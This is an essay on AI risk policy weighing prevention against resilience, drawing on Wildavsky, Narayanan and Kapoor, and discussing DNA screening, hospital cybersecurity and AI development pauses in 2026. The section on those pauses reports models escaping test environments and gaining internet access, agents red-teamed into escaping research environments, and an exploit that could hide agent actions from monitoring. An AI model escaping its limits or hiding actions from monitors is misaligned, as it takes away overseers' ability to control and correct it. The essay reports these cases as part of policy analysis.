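The nearest precedent is in medicine. Autopsies were once one of the main ways doctors discovered their mistakes, and in the mid-twentieth century American hospitals performed them on about half of the patients who died there. By the 1990s the figure was below 10%, partly because doctors trusted new scans and laboratory tests to have found the cause of death already. Yet in 2003 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues estimated that autopsies would still reveal a major missed diagnosis in roughly 8–24% of cases, depending on how selectively a hospital performed them.

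Hospitals could reverse that loss by paying for more autopsies, because pathologists can examine a body without relying on the original scan. Where AI's work has a similar independent check, the loss of human skill is a difference in degree, and practice rules can limit it, though they have drawbacks. It becomes a difference in kind if people can no longer judge a system's work themselves, have only similar systems to judge it, and would learn of a serious mistake too late to correct it.

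## Preventing harm or recovering from it

A mistake that nobody can correct has to be prevented. But no society has the resources to prevent every mistake, so regimes also prepare to recover from them. Cities have fire brigades as well as building codes, and banking has deposit insurance as well as capital rules. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought modern societies spent too much on prevention and too little on the ability to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar case about AI.

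### Anticipation and resilience

In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) replied to critics who thought the Three Mile Island accident had refuted his warnings against excessive caution. He used "anticipation" for efforts to prevent evils, and "resilience" for the capacity to overcome difficulties once they occur. He wanted a balance between them, and objected to allowing "no trials without guarantees against error". People learn which dangers are real largely from things that go wrong, so a society that allows nothing new until someone has proved it harmless will stop learning. Such proof is also expensive, because it means ruling out one imagined danger after another.

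Some invented figures show when he would be right. Suppose experts can think of 100 dangers, two of which will occur, and that preventing a danger costs 10 while recovering from it costs 100. Preventing all of them costs 1,000, while recovering from the two that occur costs 200. But if the experts can narrow the list to ten dangers that include those two, prevention costs only 100. Katzman makes the same distinction in *Book Reviews* when discussing Wildavsky's later work. He writes that anticipation is worthwhile for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, while a general ability to respond may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones.

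The balance between preventing harm and recovering from it changes if society could not recover from one of the dangers. Wildavsky had already accepted this when he and Weiner wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978) that people need to anticipate difficulties "from which we could not recover" when a slight error could spread into catastrophe. They also recognized that the number of imaginable disasters has no limit, so a society following this advice could exhaust itself guarding against disasters that never come.

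Wildavsky also argued that heavy prevention concentrates risk. If only large organisations can afford to comply with the rules, small ones disappear, and the survivors tend to respond to a surprise in the same way. Accidents become rarer, but an unexpected one is more likely to be catastrophic. For energy, he recommended a variety of sources and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it was close to dominating the supply.

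In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but thought resilience was usually better. He also argued that wealth makes societies safer by giving them resources to spare. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his comparison of two earthquakes. One in Los Angeles in 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. The comparison is better evidence for wealth than for resilience, because Los Angeles also had stricter building codes, which prevent harm in advance.

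### The argument against restricting models

Nonproliferation policies are meant to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They include export controls on chips, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such policies depend on a single chokepoint. If someone steals a model's weights, or a technical advance makes training cheap, the restriction stops working, and a society that relied on it may have no other defence.

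They expect this to happen soon after each advance, because open models are only months behind the leading ones. A government trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to add more and more restrictions. It might start by testing models before release, then ban open models, limit paid access to closed ones, and finally control what researchers may publish or where they may work. In their reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop.

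Restrictions would also leave fewer companies selling models, so each model's flaws would affect more products. Wildavsky's worry about concentration therefore applies to software as well.

Kapoor and Narayanan would instead put defences in many places, close to where harm would occur. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop attackers whether they learned their methods from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague, and it will still work after the next AI model comes out.

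Wildavsky would have called such a check anticipation, since it stops an attack before anyone is hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as resilience because their definition includes making harm less likely once a dangerous capability has spread. Their approach therefore includes some prevention, and they disagree with supporters of nonproliferation largely about whether to put the barriers around the model or around the things an attacker would need next.

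A barrier around the model can still help later defences by giving them more time. Suppose a repair programme secures 5% of the remaining vulnerable hospitals each month. If criminals get a new hacking tool six months late, the programme will have secured 26% of the vulnerable hospitals by then, or 46% if the delay is a year. Without a repair programme, no hospitals would be secured during the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can be useful in this way, but not that governments could extend it indefinitely.

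Their argument is weakest if AI might become superintelligent and uncontrollable. They acknowledge that spreading open models widely would then be dangerous, and that nonproliferation might help. They therefore separate measures that would be useful in any future, such as early-warning systems, technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers, from measures that could backfire, such as promoting open models. They would pursue the riskier measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

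People can support resilience without regarding AI as normal. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that a slow transformation can still differ in kind from every earlier one. But she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because it is even more important for defenders to keep up with an abnormal technology.

### How far governments have adopted resilience

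Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, and they give a political reason. Thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities must act to improve resilience, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. This makes restriction tempting even where it would achieve less.

DNA screening is one of the cheaper measures. A company that makes DNA to order compares each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. The industry's screening consortium, founded in 2009, estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA to order. In the United States, screening was voluntary until 2024, when the government adopted a policy requiring recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy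 within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

Consortium membership is also a weak indicator of how well a company screens. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers and that 36 shipped them.

In a more encouraging study published in 2025, Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software would miss them, then worked with the software's makers to fix it. The improved software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Defenders found the weakness through a test instead of an attack, although the fix does not help when suppliers do not screen.

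Hospitals and water companies are less prepared for cyberattacks. In a 2023 study by the US health department, 96% of hospitals said they were using outdated systems or software with known flaws. The next year, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, which handles a large share of American medical claims, through a server protected only by a password. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals in an industry survey said the attack had affected patient care. Also in 2024, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected were breaking basic rules on assessing risks and planning for emergencies. The agency had tried to make states inspect the systems' cybersecurity, but gave up after several states and water associations sued.

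The high-voltage electricity grid has had compulsory security standards for more than a decade, although most local distribution networks fall outside them. The grid had a regulator that could impose fines, while the water agency tried and failed to get inspections. Resilience needs more control than nonproliferation does over everyone outside the AI companies, including utilities, though it may need less control over the companies themselves.

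### When recovery works

Resilience works if each harm is survivable and people notice it, repair the damage faster than new damage arrives, and keep the means to recover.

In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) considers whether people can survive threats they barely understand. Venice quarantined incoming ships during the Black Death without knowing that bacteria caused the disease, so people can sometimes defend themselves without such knowledge. But Baum thinks little could make humanity resilient to an AI vastly more powerful than itself, and that lowering the probability of such an AI would do more good. That is an extreme case, and gradual progress would first produce many weaker systems, whose failures people could recover from.

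The speed of repair matters as much as the size of each shock. Suppose each shock takes 12 months to repair and the same people do all the repairs. If shocks come every 24 months, the repairers have half their time free to prepare for the next one. If shocks come every six months, five years of shocks create ten years of work, and the repairers finish only half of it in that time. To keep up, they would have to double their capacity or halve the damage from each shock.

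Irregular shocks cause delays even when their average pace is manageable. If repairers handle one shock at a time and take a year on each, shocks that arrive at random, 24 months apart on average, wait an average of six months before repairs begin. At an average of 15 months apart, the wait rises to two years, although the repairers are still free a fifth of the time over the long run. A society that looks only at averages will overestimate its spare capacity.

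AI incidents may already overlap in this way. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and another model escaped its restrictions in September. The review was still under way in late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

People also need the means to recover. *The Transboundary Crisis* points out that those who remained in New Orleans when Hurricane Katrina struck were the poor, the elderly and the sick, who could not easily recover. Governments that cannot or will not protect people may instead call on them to be resilient. A city's economy can recover while many of its former residents do not, so a regulator has to ask who has recovered as well as how much.

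### The pauses of 2026

Prevention can save resources as well as being safer. *The Shape of Ecosystem Management to Come* notes that preventing damage to forests and other ecosystems often takes far fewer resources than coping with it, but that managers still need resilience for dangers they did not consider. Pausing AI development is an unusual kind of prevention because a developer doesn't need a list of possible failures to do it, only the knowledge that its safeguards are not good enough.

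AI companies held back several times in 2026:

| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
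| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced at the time | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities | At least six weeks | Safeguards needed strengthening, though there had been no incident |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then closed the routes they had used. Reuters, citing the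 Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses combined the two strategies. A healthcare study, *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience*, cites Wildavsky's distinction between passive resilience, which only restores normal operation, and active resilience, which uses a shock to improve. OpenAI's response was active because the company looked for flaws that had not yet caused harm. It did better than the military commanders in Sagan's study, who learned little from close calls.

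The escape in September is a reason to doubt how much OpenAI had learned from what happened in July. So is an exploit found by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI also decided for itself when it had learned enough to resume.

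Anthropic's delay is the only one in the table that did not follow an incident or a failed test. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on 30 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

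Anthropic was not obliged to wait. It had once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But it meant that the November delay depended on the judgement of the company's leaders, and outsiders cannot rely on them to make the same choice next time.

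The delay is also small compared with the doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR estimated. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR cautioned the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks. If the pace has doubled, a year with six idle weeks would still bring nearly 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old pace (2 × 46/52). METR began its work before September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, so its estimate is not evidence that he failed to act on that call. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR also thinks development could speed up further by default, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

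Amodei now wants federal law to make all developers follow the same rules. They would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block a release. Outside assessors would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. OpenAI's leaders replied by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These limits would require a measure of capability, and nobody has agreed on one. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence while it tries to raise standards, and so encourages others to race too.

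The year's record supports part of Wildavsky's argument. Developers made survivable mistakes, noticed them and changed their methods before a catastrophe. But they learned from break-ins and escapes, which leave evidence and have an obvious remedy. A model that concealed its misbehaviour, or a slow fall in people's bargaining power, might never cause an incident that would make a company stop.

### Matching the strategy to the risk

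Gradual AI risk takes different forms, and recovery suits some of them much better than others:

| Condition for recovery | Misuse | Misaligned systems | Loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is survivable | Usually, but perhaps not after an engineered pandemic | So far | In the early years |
| People notice it | Usually | Only if monitoring works | Perhaps not while incomes are rising |
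| Repair keeps up | If governments fund it | Less likely as new models arrive faster | Only if institutions adapt as fast as AI spreads |
| People keep the means to recover | Usually | Only if they can work without the suspect system | No, because those means are what they lose |

Defense against misuse should rely mostly on resilience, because attackers will eventually get the tools. Better-defended hospitals and water systems also help against attackers who don't use AI. Restricting a new model for a few months can give defenders a head start. Pathogens need stronger prevention, since an infection can spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine, and placing controls at DNA suppliers is better than relying on the model alone. Chin lists checks on customers and stronger model security among the measures for intentional harm.

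For misaligned systems, prevention matters more than recovery, and it becomes more important as the systems become more capable. A developer has most control over a model before releasing it. Offline backups and staff who can work without AI limit the damage when prevention fails. But they would do little against the vastly superior AI that Baum has in mind, so a developer should not count on them to justify training one.

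Neither restricting models nor repairing damage deals well with the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A restricted model can be safe and still replace workers, and nonproliferation might even worsen the loss by leaving AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Repair is unreliable because people could permanently lose the influence they would need to demand it.

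Governments would therefore have to act early to protect the ability to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor's first group of resilience measures comes closest to this, since it includes defending the free press and fair labour markets. Governments could also reserve certain decisions for people and keep public services able to run without AI. Wildavsky's objection applies less to these measures than to most prevention, because they do not require anyone to predict a particular disaster. He wanted each generation to leave the next with more general capability, so that it could deal with unforeseen dangers.

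Combining strategies can create conflicts between them. Open models let hospitals and small countries defend themselves without depending on a few companies, but nobody can withdraw those models if they turn out to be misaligned. Closed models are easier to withdraw, but they concentrate power in whoever holds them. A government can ease the conflict by restricting a new model for a fixed period, funding repairs meanwhile, and requiring evidence about misalignment before the weights become public. Without those repairs, its defences against attackers will be no better when the restriction ends a few months later.
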